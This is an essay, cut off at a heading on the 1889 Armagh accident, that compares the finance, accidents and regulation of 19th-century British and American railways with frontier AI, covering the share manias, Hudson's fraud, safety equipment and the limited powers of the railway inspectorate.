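# Privately financed railroads as a precedent for frontier AI: finance, accidents and regulation

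## How railways were financed and what made them dangerous

Steam railways spread through Britain and the United States from the 1820s onwards. They made moving people and goods far cheaper and quicker, but they also killed passengers, bystanders and a great many of their own workers. Most of the money came from investors who wanted a return. Frontier AI is similar enough that the railways may hold lessons for it. Its builders expect it to change a great deal, several of them say that it is dangerous, and investors are paying for it. People cite the railways in support of two claims in particular. One is that investors' money made the railways more dangerous than they had to be. The other is that governments could wait for the harm and regulate afterwards, and that this worked.

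Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, analyse data and draft reports. A handful of companies train and run them in data centres full of specialised chips. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for this largely by selling stakes to outside investors. Google and Meta pay largely with profits from older businesses, which might otherwise have gone to their shareholders. Lenders and paying customers cover some of the rest. Economists have also drawn the comparison with railways. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) cites American railroad building as the well-known example of entrepreneurs racing to build capacity that then far exceeded immediate needs.

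### From charter to traffic

The promoters of a railway (the merchants, landowners and engineers who proposed it) went to the legislature before building, because a long line crossed many owners' land and any one of them could hold out for a ruinous price. In Britain they needed an Act of Parliament, and in the United States usually a state charter. Either document created the company as a legal person, set out the route at least in outline, allowed the company to raise capital, and gave it the power to make landowners sell.

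Once it had its charter, the company sold shares. A shareholder owns part of the company and gets a dividend if there is profit to distribute. Early British companies mostly sold partly paid shares. The buyer put down a small deposit and owed the rest, which the company demanded in instalments, known as calls, as the work went on. Someone who paid £2 down on a £20 share still owed £18. This suited construction, because the costs were spread over several years. It also let people commit to buying more shares than they could afford, which did a lot of damage in the British share manias of the 1840s.

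The company could also borrow by selling bonds, which are loans divided into tradable pieces. The interest on them, plus the rent on any track the company leased, made up its fixed charges, which it owed regardless of traffic. American railroads relied more on bonds than British ones did. This mattered in bad years because bondholders who got no interest could go to court, unlike shareholders who got no dividend. An American court would then often put the railroad into receivership, appointing someone to keep the insolvent line running while the creditors rearranged its debts.

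A railway had to be built before it could carry traffic, so investors had to commit most of the money before anyone knew how much traffic there would be. In the American West, companies often built ahead of settlement and hoped that farms would follow.

### Expensive to build, cheap to run

Cuttings, bridges, rails and stations cost the same to build whether ten trains a day use them or one. Once they are built, an extra train adds only the cost of some coal, some wages and a little wear. The economist Arthur Hadley used a simple example in *Railroad Transportation* (1885) to work out the consequences. A railroad carries 100,000 tons of freight a month between two places at 25 cents a ton, earning $25,000. Of this, $10,000 pays for running the trains and handling the freight, $5,000 for repairs and general expenses, and $10,000 for interest on the cost of construction. Only the first item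 varies with the traffic.

Now suppose a competitor builds a parallel line and cuts the rate. If the old line matches each cut and keeps all its freight, its monthly finances are as follows.

| Rate per ton | Revenue | Left after running costs | Shortfall on repairs and interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 cents | $25,000 | $15,000 | none |
| 20 cents | $20,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 15 cents | $15,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
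| 11 cents | $11,000 | $1,000 | $14,000 |
| Refuses the freight | $0 | $0 | $15,000 |

At 11 cents the company loses 14 cents on every ton it carries. If it refuses the freight it loses 15 cents on every ton it doesn't carry. So it keeps going, and the floor under the price is the 10 cents a ton that the trains cost to run, well below the 25 cents that the whole railway costs. A grocer in this position would stop selling for a while, because most of his expenses stop when his sales do. Nor does bankruptcy clear the field. The track stays where it is, a receiver runs it, and a line that has stopped paying interest can undercut its solvent neighbours. (The real proportions were less stark than Hadley's. In 1910 interest and taxes together took about 27 per cent of American railroads' spending, and in the depressed year of 1895 about 33 per cent, where his example has interest alone at 40.)

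Even without a rate war, two competing lines could fail to earn enough to cover their interest. Suppose that they have the same costs and split the traffic evenly at 25 cents. Each earns $12,500, spends $5,000 on running trains and $5,000 on upkeep, and has $2,500 left towards $10,000 of interest. Promoters built second lines anyway because they saw a route that was earning well, and Hadley observed that newcomers could usually expect the established company to come to terms with them before long. Sometimes neither company was there first. In 1886, according to a historian's essay on the website Bunk, the Atchison, Topeka and Santa Fe and the Missouri Pacific both built west from the Great Bend of the Arkansas River. A rush of investment like this into one technology is a mania, and it is also a bubble only if prices rise above what later earnings justify.

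The same cost structure produces monopoly. Many towns had one railway and no prospect of another, so a company losing money between two large cities could recover some of it from customers at the stations in between. Charging different customers or places different prices for similar carriage is called rate discrimination. Where lines did compete, each had a strong reason to agree on rates with the others, or to go further and form a pool, in which they shared out the traffic or the earnings. Hadley was advocating a policy, since he thought such agreements unavoidable and wanted the law to recognise them, but the underlying cost structure is not much disputed. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) also explains in a modern report on railroad rates that a railroad cannot recover its full costs if it charges everyone only the cost of one more unit of service.

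These figures suggest a possible link between finance and safety, which Hadley's argument about competition did not pursue. A railroad in financial trouble has to pay for fuel and wages to run its trains, and if it misses interest payments it may lose control of the railway. But it can put off repairs for a few months without creditors taking it to court. This seems the most plausible way for investors' money to lead to an accident, and it depends on debt more than on private ownership as such. If shareholders had put up all the capital in the example, the $10,000 would be a dividend that the company could skip. Whether railroads in financial trouble had more accidents is an empirical question that the arithmetic can't settle.

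### How private was the money?

"Privately financed" here means that investors who expected a return paid for most of a railway, but the state was still involved. Even the British companies, which raised their capital from the public, depended on Parliament for the power of compulsory purchase.

American governments went much further. Congress gave companies land beside their tracks, states lent them money or bought their securities, and towns and counties voted them bonds for fear that the line would go to a rival town. One estimate is that state and national governments had pledged about a fifth of the construction cost of the 47,000 miles of American line that existed in 1870, and that local contributions made up at least another fifth. That leaves three-fifths or less for private investors, so the money was still mainly private, but not by a wide margin. Some of the public aid was worth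 little. One Texas company sold its land grant for sixteen cents an acre.

Some states in continental Europe built or bought railways themselves. The Belgian state planned and built the country's trunk lines from the 1830s. Prussia began with private companies, supported some of them with guarantees, built other lines at its own expense, and bought most of the large private ones from 1879. State railways still faced the pressures of high fixed costs, and Hadley noted that those on the Continent joined pools with their private competitors. But public ownership changed who bore a loss, since a state railway that failed to cover its interest could turn to the taxpayer.

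### What could go wrong

A train is heavy, runs on a smooth surface and cannot swerve. At 40 miles an hour it covers more than 58 feet a second. Charles Francis Adams's *Notes on Railroad Accidents* (1879) cites English trials of 1875 in which a locomotive and thirteen cars, moving at 45 miles an hour, took at least a minute and half a mile to stop. Adams had been a railroad commissioner in Massachusetts for ten years. He wrote partly to promote better brakes and signals, so his enthusiasm for them should be treated with some caution, but the stopping distance explains most of the dangers described below.

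A driver who rounded a curve and saw a stationary train ahead often could not stop in time to avoid a collision. On single track, which was common in America, two trains could also collide head-on if one crew misread its orders.

Trains derailed when a wheel, axle or rail broke, or when somebody set the points wrongly. Points (a "switch" in America) are the movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another. Even a tiny fault could cause a derailment. At Angola, New York, in 1867, an axle with a bend too slight to see caused a wheel to jump the rails about 1,200 feet short of a bridge. The crew could not stop the train in that distance, and the last car fell off the bridge.

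Some bridges collapsed under trains that had grown heavier and faster, according to *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993), a history from the American railroad safety regulator. Boilers exploded because companies maintained them badly or crews misused them. The first American railroad worker to die in service was a fireman who, according to reports at the time, had held down the safety valve because the noise annoyed him.

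Trainmen, who rode, braked and coupled the trains, also faced danger every working day from coupling and braking. The usual American freight coupler was the link and pin, an iron loop that fitted into a socket on each car and was held by a pin dropped through it. A man had to stand between the cars as they came together, guide the loop in by hand and pull his fingers out before the cars met. Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads* calls missing fingers the badge of the experienced worker. Each freight car also had its own hand brake, which a brakeman worked by turning a wheel from the top of the moving car. Men fell off or struck overhead obstructions.

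Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, attributes America's worse safety record compared with Britain's to long distances, thin traffic and high wages. American companies mostly carried freight, which was more dangerous to handle than passengers, and they economised on capital and labour, so they built cheaply and installed few signals. He also cites a legal climate in which an injured worker cost his employer very little. Private investors financed the railways of both countries, so private finance alone can't explain the difference.

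### Signals, brakes and couplers

Before block working, companies kept trains apart by time, letting each train leave a station a set number of minutes after the one ahead. Adams reports that on one of the principal Massachusetts railroads, the station-master showed the passing driver the length of the gap by holding up one finger for each minute. The gap shrank as soon as the first train slowed down, and avoiding a collision then depended on somebody running back with a flag. Block working keeps trains apart by distance. The company divides the line into sections and allows only one train at a time on each track of a section. *Block-Signal Systems and Appliances for the Automatic Control of Railway Trains* (Interstate Commerce Commission, 1907) describes a simple telegraph version, in which the signal at the entrance stays at "stop" until the operator at the next station reports that the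 last train has arrived and cleared the track. This prevents one train from running into another if the operators follow the rules and the drivers obey the signals, but it doesn't prevent accidents with other causes, such as a broken axle.

The equipment could be cheap. The Interstate Commerce Commission estimated that an extra telegraph wire cost about $30 a mile and a signal $75 or less for each station. Wages were the main expense, and a purpose-built signal cabin cost $1,200 to $1,500 a year to staff and maintain. The system paid for itself on crowded lines, where it let trains follow one another more closely, but companies were slow to adopt it on quiet lines, where it was mostly an expense.

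Interlocking prevents a signalman from setting the points for one track and then showing "clear" for another. An interlocking frame brings all the levers together in one cabin and connects them mechanically, so that moving one lever locks every other lever that would conflict with it. A simple junction with two levers for points and four for signals, each with two positions, has 64 possible combinations. Only 13 of them are safe, and the frame makes the other 51 impossible. At Cannon Street station in London, which had nearly seventy levers, 808 combinations were safe. Adams quotes an English engineer as saying that the total number of combinations there "can be expressed only by millions". Interlocking did not stop a driver from running past a signal at danger.

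A continuous automatic brake shortens the half-mile stopping distance. With hand brakes, the driver whistled, and brakemen along the train then began turning their brake wheels. George Westinghouse's air brake, patented in 1869, used a pump on the locomotive to send compressed air through pipes under the cars and press the brake blocks against every wheel at once. If a pipe leaked or the train broke in two, the brakes in this first version failed, and the driver might learn of it only when he needed them. In 1872 Westinghouse reversed the design so that air pressure held the brakes off and any loss of pressure applied them.

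Adams compares two English derailments to show the value of automatic brakes. In November 1876, a car in the middle of an express doing about 60 miles an hour left the rails near Heeley. The train separated, the automatic brakes stopped the rear carriages, and nobody died. In March 1877, an express without automatic brakes derailed near Morpeth at about 25 miles an hour. The carriages drove into one another and five passengers died. The accidents had different causes, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it is clear enough how the brakes helped. The standard objection was that brakes that applied themselves would keep stopping trains for no reason. On the North Eastern Railway, they did so eight times in 138,000 miles, for a few minutes each time.

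The automatic coupler joins two cars when they bump together, so no one has to stand between them. In Eli Janney's design, which became the American standard, the two halves hook together like the curled fingers of two hands. It protected trainmen rather than passengers, though it also took up the slack that made link-and-pin trains lurch. But it only works if both cars have matching couplers, and American freight cars passed from one company's trains to another's. A railroad that fitted every car it owned still had to send men between cars whenever another company's link-and-pin car arrived. Air brakes had a similar problem, since a car without an air pipe cut off the air to all the cars behind it. A company benefited from block signals as soon as it installed them on its own track, but much of the benefit of couplers and freight brakes came only when other companies had installed them too.

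## Britain, 1825–1850: share manias and the collapse of railway shares

British investors rushed into railways twice in the first half of the nineteenth century. Those who held on to their shares after the first rush did well, but most investors in the second lost heavily. An earlier general share boom, in 1824–25, led to few lines, and railways made up only about 7 per cent of the capital that its promoters tried to raise. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, changed investors' minds. Its promoters had assumed in the prospectus that it would win half of the stage-coach passengers between the two towns. It won nearly all of them, along with many people who had never travelled by coach.

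The figures below come mainly from two 2010 works by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko: *This time is different*, on the 1830s, and *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, on the 1840s. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything the country produced in a year.

| | Mania of the 1830s | Mania of the 1840s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miles that Parliament authorised | 201 in 1835, 956 in 1836, 544 in 1837 | 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845, 4,538 in 1846, 1,354 in 1847 |
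| Miles open | 338 in 1835, 2,044 in 1843 | 2,044 in 1843, 7,336 in 1852 |
| Peak railway investment | about 2% of GDP (1838 and 1839) | about 7% of GDP (1847) |
| Share prices | on most lines, less than holders had paid in (January 1840); well above it by 1844 | index of 167.9 in July 1845, 60.5 in October 1849 |

Companies finished almost everything they started in the 1830s. In the 1840s they built a little over half of what Parliament authorised.

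### The mania that paid

For several years the first mania looked like a mistake. Share prices fell sharply after 1836, most lines cost about twice their estimates, and the heaviest spending came in 1838 and 1839, when the economy was depressed. By January 1840 three well-placed lines, including the Liverpool and Manchester, were worth more than their shareholders had put in. But a group of other leading lines, into which investors had paid £18.0 million, had a market value of £14.9 million. A Bristol and Exeter share with £40 paid on it sold for £15. Some holders paid buyers to take their shares to avoid further calls for payment.

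The lines then opened and attracted traffic. Odlyzko follows an investor who held one £50 share in what became the London and South Western Railway and bought a proportionate part of every later issue. By the end of 1843 the investor had paid in £95.50 and owned shares worth £172. The dividend for the second half of 1844 came to 9.7 per cent a year on the money invested, when government bonds paid about 3 per cent. That railway did better than most. Across the established railways, dividends averaged 4.4 per cent of paid-up capital at the start of 1843 and 7.3 per cent in July 1847, according to the financial historian Gareth Campbell's *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (2012). Investors in slightly risky shares at the time expected about 4 per cent.

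Odlyzko denies that the mania of the 1830s was a bubble because, although prices rose and then collapsed, later earnings justified them. He is right as of 1845, and that date matters a great deal because people were then deciding whether to invest again. But by the end of 1850 the average dividend on the established lines had dropped to 2.9 per cent, partly because of what their owners did in the second mania.

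### A £50 share for £5

In both manias, investors usually bought partly paid shares. An investor might pay £5 towards a £50 share. If the market then came to expect a fully paid share to be worth £55, the partly paid share would sell for about £10 (ignoring interest), because its new owner would still have £45 to pay. The first investor would double his money. If he had paid the full £50 at the start, the same £5 rise would have earned him 10 per cent.

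An investor who puts down a £5 deposit on a £50 share and keeps it still owes £45. If the market price of a fully paid share falls to £45, his deposit is worth nothing. At £40, he would have to pay somebody £5 to take the share. A person with £500 could buy ten of these shares outright, or put deposits on a hundred and owe another £4,500.

Deposits on new railway shares averaged less than a tenth of what shareholders had agreed to pay, according to Campbell's *Bubbles and Leverage* (2010). In 1845, people who subscribed to a new company and sold on its first day of trading roughly doubled their deposits on average, even after allowing for that day's general movement in railway shares. This covers only companies that got a stock market listing, which most never did. If these subscribers had paid for their shares in full, their percentage gains would have been modest. At the peak of the market,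 almost 200 new railways had a listing, but the money deposited would have paid for fewer than twenty of them.

Prices peaked in the summer of 1845 and had fallen by 18 per cent by the end of November. Most of the spending came later, because Parliament had to approve a line and the company had to survey it and buy land before construction could start. Railway investment was £13.1 million in 1845, £30.0 million in 1846 and £43.9 million in 1847, when it made up half of all investment in the country. Another £58 million followed in 1848 and 1849. Some of this money was borrowed, but a great deal came from calls, which required shareholders to pay further instalments on their shares while those shares were losing value. Campbell found that prices fell substantially in the weeks when companies made calls, as one would expect if people were selling some shares to pay for others.

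If a shareholder was two months late with a call, the company could cancel the share or sue for the money. Some companies in the earlier mania had preferred to cancel. By 1843 the Cheltenham and Great Western had cancelled about 1,800 of the 7,500 shares it issued because the holders hadn't paid. In records from August 1848, Campbell found more defaults where a share was worth less than the instalment due on it. Some investors evidently treated the deposit as the most they could lose, although a company could sue them for the rest.

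Shareholders could also vote to abandon a line, and some did. Others had already spent so much that a small return from finishing looked better than none. Several leading companies announced only in October 1848 that they would drop much of what they had planned. By then, companies short of cash had borrowed at high rates and issued preference shares, which have first claim on the profits. Preference shareholders mostly did well, and ordinary shareholders received what was left.

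### How a 7 per cent return became 2.5

Odlyzko estimates that the new lines cost about 50 per cent more than planned and that their revenues were 30 to 40 per cent below forecast. He also estimates that operating expenses took about half of revenue, compared with the 40 per cent the promoters had expected.

If promoters expected a line to cost £100,000 and return 7 per cent, a typical official forecast in the 1840s, it would need revenue of about £11,700 to leave £7,000 after running costs of 40 per cent of revenue. If revenue were 35 per cent lower, at £7,600, and running costs took half of it, only £3,800 would be left. If the line also cost £150,000 to build, the return would be about 2.5 per cent, less than the owner could have got from government bonds without risk. In the 1830s promoters had forecast 10 to 15 per cent, so a line could miss its forecast badly and still be profitable.

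The network also expanded into poorer territory. A committee of inquiry into the York and North Midland Railway found in 1849 that the parts authorised before the mania were yielding 7.0 per cent, those authorised in 1845 0.6 per cent, and those authorised in 1846 less than 0.1 per cent. Charlotte Brontë, who held shares in the company, wrote that they had originally cost £50, risen to £120 and then fallen to £20.

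### Could investors have known?

Odlyzko thinks investors could have foreseen the collapse using ordinary arithmetic. Railway companies in both manias relied on "traffic takers", who counted the people and goods moving by road and canal and estimated what a railway would carry. Their forecasts in the 1830s were remarkably accurate, although Odlyzko argues that this was because several false assumptions cancelled out. In the 1840s they applied the same method to each proposed line separately, and nobody added up the forecasts.

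British railways took in about £6 million in 1845. Odlyzko calculates that investors were implicitly expecting about £60 million a year by 1850 or 1852, more than a tenth of GDP. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million. Contemporaries had no GDP figures, but they knew what they paid in tax, and the national government collected only about £60 million a year from the whole country. The writer Dionysius Lardner published the essentials of this argument in October 1846, but investors carried on, in what Odlyzko calls a collective hallucination.

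*The Times*, the *Economist* and the businessman and MP James Morrison were famous sceptics of the mania, but their criticism didn't help investors much. They argued mostly that railways would drain capital from the rest of the economy, and none of them denied that the lines would make money. Morrison worried that, as monopolies, the railways would make far too much. Someone deciding whether to buy shares could easily have taken that as encouragement.

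Campbell disagrees that investors were irrational. He compared the share prices of established, dividend-paying railways with those of 22 large companies in other businesses for each of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850. A simple comparison of dividends with share prices makes the railways look significantly overpriced for 80 weeks. But it is sensible to pay more for a share whose dividend is about to rise, and railway dividends kept rising until 1847. The overpricing disappeared when Campbell allowed for actual dividend growth over the next two years, but returned for 41 weeks when he allowed for six years of growth. He concludes that investors were "myopic" but rational, since they forecast the near future correctly and priced railways consistently with other companies' shares.

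He also thinks the longer view was harder to take than it looks in hindsight. Most railways had paid dividends only since about 1840. The first reports of potato blight came in September 1845, and few people could have foreseen the famine and financial crisis that followed. Until the deadline for submitting plans to Parliament, at the end of November 1845, no one could be sure how many competing lines there would be.

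Uncertainty about the technology may also explain the fall in share prices. On one theory, an invention becomes a riskier investment as it spreads, because its success becomes tied to that of the whole economy, and this lowers share prices even if investors are rational. The theory implies that railway shares should have been most volatile when they were cheapest, in April 1850. Campbell found that they were most volatile in 1845 and 1848, so he rejects the theory as the main explanation.

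Neither side's evidence fully supports its conclusion. Odlyzko claims that investors could have known for certain by the middle of 1846, and concedes that the case for mid-1845 is weaker. But prices had peaked by August 1845, so his arithmetic is a better argument for stopping construction than for never starting it. Campbell's main test leaves out the new lines, which paid no dividends and absorbed much of the money. He shows that their shares were cheaper than those of established railways relative to the capital paid in or promised, but admits that this is a crude measure. His rational investors also looked only two years ahead, which is a very short horizon for a railway and roughly what Odlyzko complains about. The two disagree mainly about how easily investors could have looked further ahead.

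Much of the money pledged during the Railway Mania came from people who knew about business, so the mania cannot be blamed only on inexperienced investors such as widows and clergymen. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, examined the subscription lists that Parliament printed. Women and clergymen had pledged 1.2 per cent of the capital and merchants 30.7 per cent. The top 1 per cent of subscribers accounted for almost a third. The lists probably understate small investors' share, because the 1846 list left out anyone who had subscribed less than £2,000 and subscribers often sold to other people. Keeping the public out of an investment that experienced merchants misjudge on this scale would not be enough to make it safe.

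### George Hudson

The most notorious figure in the mania was George Hudson, a Yorkshire farmer's son who inherited a fortune and built a group of companies that included four of the largest railways in Britain. The newspapers called him the Railway King. The economist Tim Harford recounts in *Are bubbles good, actually?* (2025) that Hudson kept his companies looking profitable by paying dividends out of newly raised capital. Hudson also had companies he controlled buy his shares from him at above the market price.

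Paying dividends out of capital works because shareholders can't easily see where the money comes from. A railway with £1 million of paid-up capital that earns £40,000 can honestly pay 4 per cent. If it adds £60,000 that it raised by selling new shares to fund a branch line, it can pay 10 per cent. The high dividend raises the share price and makes the next issue easier to sell. Eventually the company has to build the branch line and doesn't have the money. Leaving wear and tear out of the accounts and distributing the difference has a similar but milder effect.

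Historians dispute how far the fraud extended beyond Hudson. Some have called the whole mania a swindle. Campbell notes that inquiries found plenty of malpractice in Hudson's companies but little in others. Campbell and Turner also found that railway directors and other insiders did no better from their investments in new lines than other experienced investors, which would be surprising if the swindle had been general. Serious evidence against Hudson came out only in 1849, almost four years after prices had peaked, so exposure of the fraud can't have started the fall, though it did make the end of it worse. Hudson ended up in exile in France.

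### Parliament's attempts at control

Hudson was also a Member of Parliament, which protected him for a while because creditors could not have a sitting member arrested for debt while the House of Commons was in session. William Chaplin, the chairman of the London and South Western, also became an MP. Both men therefore sat in the legislature that granted railway charters. Many more members held railway shares, and Campbell and Turner found that about a quarter of all MPs had subscribed to new lines. As a precaution, Parliament required a committee deciding on a railway bill to have five members, each of whom had to sign a declaration that neither he nor his constituents had an interest in it. This limited what an MP could do for his own line, but it did not curb the House's general enthusiasm for railways.

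Rival companies opposed each other before these committees. A vice-chairman of one railway alleged that the subscription list of the proposed London and York line was full of invented people. An inquiry found four invented people among the 1,101 names and concluded that he had only wanted to obstruct the scheme. He succeeded temporarily, as Parliament did not authorise the line that session.

In 1844 the government tried twice to regulate the railways more systematically. William Gladstone, then President of the Board of Trade (the ministry responsible for commerce), chaired a committee that expected the railways to expand greatly. This led to the Railway Regulation Act of that year, which Parliament passed in a weaker form than he had first proposed because the companies lobbied hard against it. The Act's financial clauses applied only to lines authorised from 1844 onwards, and only after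 21 years.

If such a line had averaged profits of 10 per cent or more on its paid-up capital over the previous three years, the Treasury could lower its fares and charges to bring profits down to that level, but then had to make up any shortfall below 10 per cent from public money. The state could also buy the line, whatever its profits, for 25 times its average annual profit. At that price, a railway earning 4 per cent would fetch exactly what its shareholders had put in, and one earning 10 per cent would fetch two and a half times as much. A company earning less than 10 per cent could ask an arbitrator for more by arguing that its prospects were better than its record. The government needed a further Act of Parliament to use either power.

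No government ever used either power. The Act addressed the danger Morrison saw, that monopolies would make too much money, but over the next five years the danger to investors was that the lines would make too little. Average dividends on the established railways never got near 10 per cent, so a law that provided for dividends above that level can't have put many people off buying shares.

The government also tried to plan the network. In August 1844 the Board of Trade set up a panel of five under Lord Dalhousie to advise Parliament on which competing schemes to prefer. This was the nearest Britain came to what Belgium had done in the 1830s, when the state chose the main routes itself. But the panel could only make recommendations. Disappointed promoters accused it of favouritism, parliamentary committees overrode it, and the Prime Minister, Sir Robert Peel, declined to make its recommendations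 government policy. The government wound it up in the summer of 1845, just before the wildest months of the mania. Campbell and Turner count 562 applications to Parliament by the end of that year. Parliament judged them without an overall plan for the network, and in 1846 it authorised nearly twice the mileage open at the start of the year.

A body with some money or power behind it might have done better, though it would have faced the same lobbying. Parliament might not have accepted one, given how many of its members and their constituents wanted a railway. The government took much the same approach to safety, using inspectors who could advise companies but mostly couldn't compel them.

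### Was it a good way to get a network?

The usual defence of the mania, that investors lost money but the country got its railways, has some merit. Investors were right that Britain would want many more railways. The network eventually grew to about 24,000 miles, and by 1905 it was earning £109 million a year, well above the £60 million that investors had implicitly expected half a century too early. Passengers also saved a lot of time, and shareholders could not capture most of the value of that saving. If nobody builds until they are sure of being paid for such benefits, useful projects may go unbuilt for a long time.

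Harford put this argument to Odlyzko and to William Quinn and John Turner, who wrote a history of financial bubbles, and reports that they were "less sanguine". Quinn objects that the mania produced a badly designed network, with effects that last to this day, whereas much of Europe planned its railways centrally. Promoters duplicated each other's routes, and established companies built unprofitable lines to keep rivals out. Odlyzko considers the 1830s mania a success for investors who persevered, but he won't claim that for the 1840s or for a further mania in the 1860s. He thinks it debatable whether the public gained as much from the 1860s mania as investors lost.

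Quinn finds it reassuring that a bubble does limited damage when it bursts if the banks have stayed out of it, as he thinks they did in the 1840s. The damage was probably limited compared with the worst banking collapses, but it wasn't confined to shareholders. In the autumn of 1847 credit dried up, many merchants failed, and the government had to let the Bank of England issue more banknotes than the law allowed. A parliamentary committee named railway spending as one of several causes.

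## Britain, 1840–1889: safety inspectors with little power to compel

Parliament created the railway inspectorate in 1840 but gave its inspectors few powers for almost fifty years. They were army officers from the Royal Engineers who worked for the Board of Trade. The Act of 1840 allowed them to inspect any railway and obliged companies to report every accident that injured someone. Their first investigation was at Howden in Yorkshire that August, where a large iron casting had fallen from a wagon in a passenger train and derailed the train, killing five passengers.

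At first the inspectors could only comment on a new line before it opened. From 1842 the Board could postpone the opening if the works or track were incomplete, or if the company had too few staff to run the line safely. This power mattered because a company earned nothing from a new line until trains ran, but it applied only to the opening. If an inspector later thought a junction dangerous, he could only tell the company, which was free to ignore him.

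### The Dee Bridge

Even on new lines, the inspectors could only stop what they recognised as dangerous. In September 1846, during the building boom that followed the share mania, the Chester and Holyhead Railway finished a bridge over the River Dee at Chester. Robert Stephenson, one of the most eminent engineers in the country, designed it. Each girder was made of three large iron castings joined end to end and strengthened with wrought-iron bars along its length. General Charles Pasley of the inspectorate approved the bridge, and local trains began to use it.

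A beam bends slightly under a train's weight, squeezing its top edge and stretching its bottom edge. Cast iron resists squeezing well but is brittle when stretched. Stephenson relied on the wrought-iron bars to make up for this weakness, but he had anchored them to the girder, so they moved with it when it bent and gave almost no support. On 24 May 1847 the bridge was also carrying a new layer of track stone, which Stephenson had added to protect its timbers from fire. That evening a girder broke under a local train, the carriages fell into the river and five people died.

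The investigating inspector ran a locomotive over the remaining girders and found that they sagged several inches. He concluded that repeated bending had weakened the broken girder and that the bars had not reinforced it at all. Stephenson maintained that the train had left the rails and struck the girder, but eyewitnesses had seen the girder break first, and the inquest jury agreed with the inspector. In 1849 a Royal Commission (a formal government inquiry) condemned the use of such strengthened cast-iron girders in railway bridges. The Dee Bridge's replacement was made of wrought iron.

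The Dee inquiry discredited one design but did much less about the older ironwork that companies already owned, and plain cast-iron girders stayed in use. One broke at Wootton in Warwickshire in 1861 and killed the driver and fireman of a goods train. The engineer Sir John Fowler reviewed similar bridges and recommended replacing them only after another girder broke under a Brighton express at Norwood Junction in 1891.

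The collapse also left the inspectors in an awkward position, because one of them had passed a bad design by a famous engineer. In 1849 the officer who had investigated the Dee Bridge refused to pass a viaduct at Torksey because he distrusted its tubular girders, which were a new design. The Institution of Civil Engineers protested that he was clearly wrong. Threatened with a parliamentary inquiry, the inspectorate approved the viaduct unaltered. The Board later held that an inspector should check a design against established practice and leave responsibility for anything new in it to the engineer. That was a reasonable division of labour, but it meant that the inspectors offered the least protection when a design was new and untested.

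### Reports and returns

The inspectors were more useful after an accident. They questioned the staff, worked out the sequence of events and recommended changes. At first their reports went to the Board, which later included them in its reports to Parliament. An Act of 1871 let inspectors summon witnesses and demand papers, extended their inspections to new works on existing lines, and allowed the Board to publish each report directly.

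Parliament then made companies disclose what safety equipment they had. The signalling form, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book's *Railway Regulation Act (Returns of Signal Arrangements, Working, & C.) 1873*, had one column for the length of line on the "absolute block system" and another for lines that used the telegraph in looser ways. Companies also had to count the sidings and crossovers with and without interlocked points and signals. An Act of 1878 required similar returns on continuous brakes.

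Publicity of this kind depends on accurate returns. Francis Channing, a Liberal MP, introduced a Bill for compulsory safety measures in 1886. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he told the House of Commons that the companies' returns were untrustworthy. He said some companies that reported absolute block working still let trains into occupied sections with a warning to the driver. The Somerset and Dorset Railway had reported a single-track line as worked on the block system, until a fatal accident revealed that an official in Bath was arranging by telegraph where trains should pass each other. Channing was arguing for a Bill and presumably picked his worst examples, but returns were a weak safeguard if only an accident could correct them.

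### Should the Board be able to give orders?

The inspectors' three main remedies were interlocking, block working and continuous brakes, which came to be known as "lock, block and brake". The inspectors disagreed about whether the Board should be able to impose them. After a fatal accident at Walton Junction in 1862, Captain Henry Tyler recommended improvements, but the company did not make them. Eight people died in another accident there in 1867, and the only person facing trial was a signalman of thirty years' service. Colonel William Yolland, who reported on the 1867 accident, questioned whether inquiries were worth holding if the Board could not order companies to act.

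Tyler opposed compulsion even though the company had ignored his advice. Like successive governments, he wanted the companies alone to be responsible for passengers' safety. If the Board prescribed a signal and it failed, managers could blame the Board, and they might take less care in the meantime. This worry is easier to understand given that a government inspector had approved the Dee Bridge before it collapsed.

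Channing replied that the companies bore little responsibility as things stood. Running a train for a mile cost them between 30 pence and a little over 36 pence, of which compensation for injuries made up between a sixth of a penny and a halfpenny. He called this less than 1 per cent, though his figures give a range of about 0.5 to 1.7 per cent. Even at the higher figure, a company had little financial reason to re-equip its trains. He also could not recall a director standing trial after a fatal accident, though signalmen and drivers often did.

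The companies also objected to the cost, and they could not agree on a brake. After trials at Newark in 1875, the Board sent them a circular asking for brakes that acted instantly, applied themselves and worked throughout the train. The companies still chose different designs, and some had to fit two or three kinds to one carriage so that it could run in other companies' trains. A manager could reasonably hesitate to pay for a brake that neighbouring companies might reject. Others distrusted automatic brakes altogether. The chairman of the London and North Western reportedly said that anyone who trusted his safety to one must be mad.

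John Brunner, a Liberal MP, made a more general objection in 1889. According to Hansard, he argued that passengers and workers would be safer in the long run if officials did not choose the equipment. He was happy for Parliament and the press to put pressure on managers, but wanted the people who understood railways best to make the decisions.

By then the inspectors had been pressing the companies in this way for decades. After a crash at Wennington Junction in 1880, one inspector wrote that the Board had told every company more than twenty years earlier that passenger trains needed more brake power, and that most of the principal companies had resisted. In 1877 a Royal Commission recommended giving the Board stronger powers. A government Bill of 1884 and Channing's Bill of 1886 both proposed this, but neither became law.

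The Board found some ways round its lack of powers. It made block working a condition of opening new lines. When an established company asked Parliament for additional powers, the Board sometimes held up the Bill until the company agreed to improve its older lines too. Channing thought the results excellent, but he wanted the Board to have the power openly, by statute, so that it would not have to rely on "stratagem and obstruction".

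### Uneven progress by 1889

The government gave Parliament figures for brakes in June 1889. In England, 18 per cent of passenger rolling stock had no continuous brakes and 22 per cent had continuous brakes that were not automatic, leaving 60 per cent with the automatic continuous brakes the Board wanted. In Scotland, 40 per cent had no continuous brakes. In all of Ireland, one engine and six vehicles had automatic continuous brakes.

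Figures for block working and interlocking are less reliable, because they depend on the returns that Channing criticised. But the facts about the Great Northern Railway of Ireland were not disputed. According to Hansard, the government confirmed that the company used block working on 23 of its 518 miles (about 4 per cent) and had no engine or carriage with a brake that met the Board's requirements.

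### Armagh, 12 June 1889

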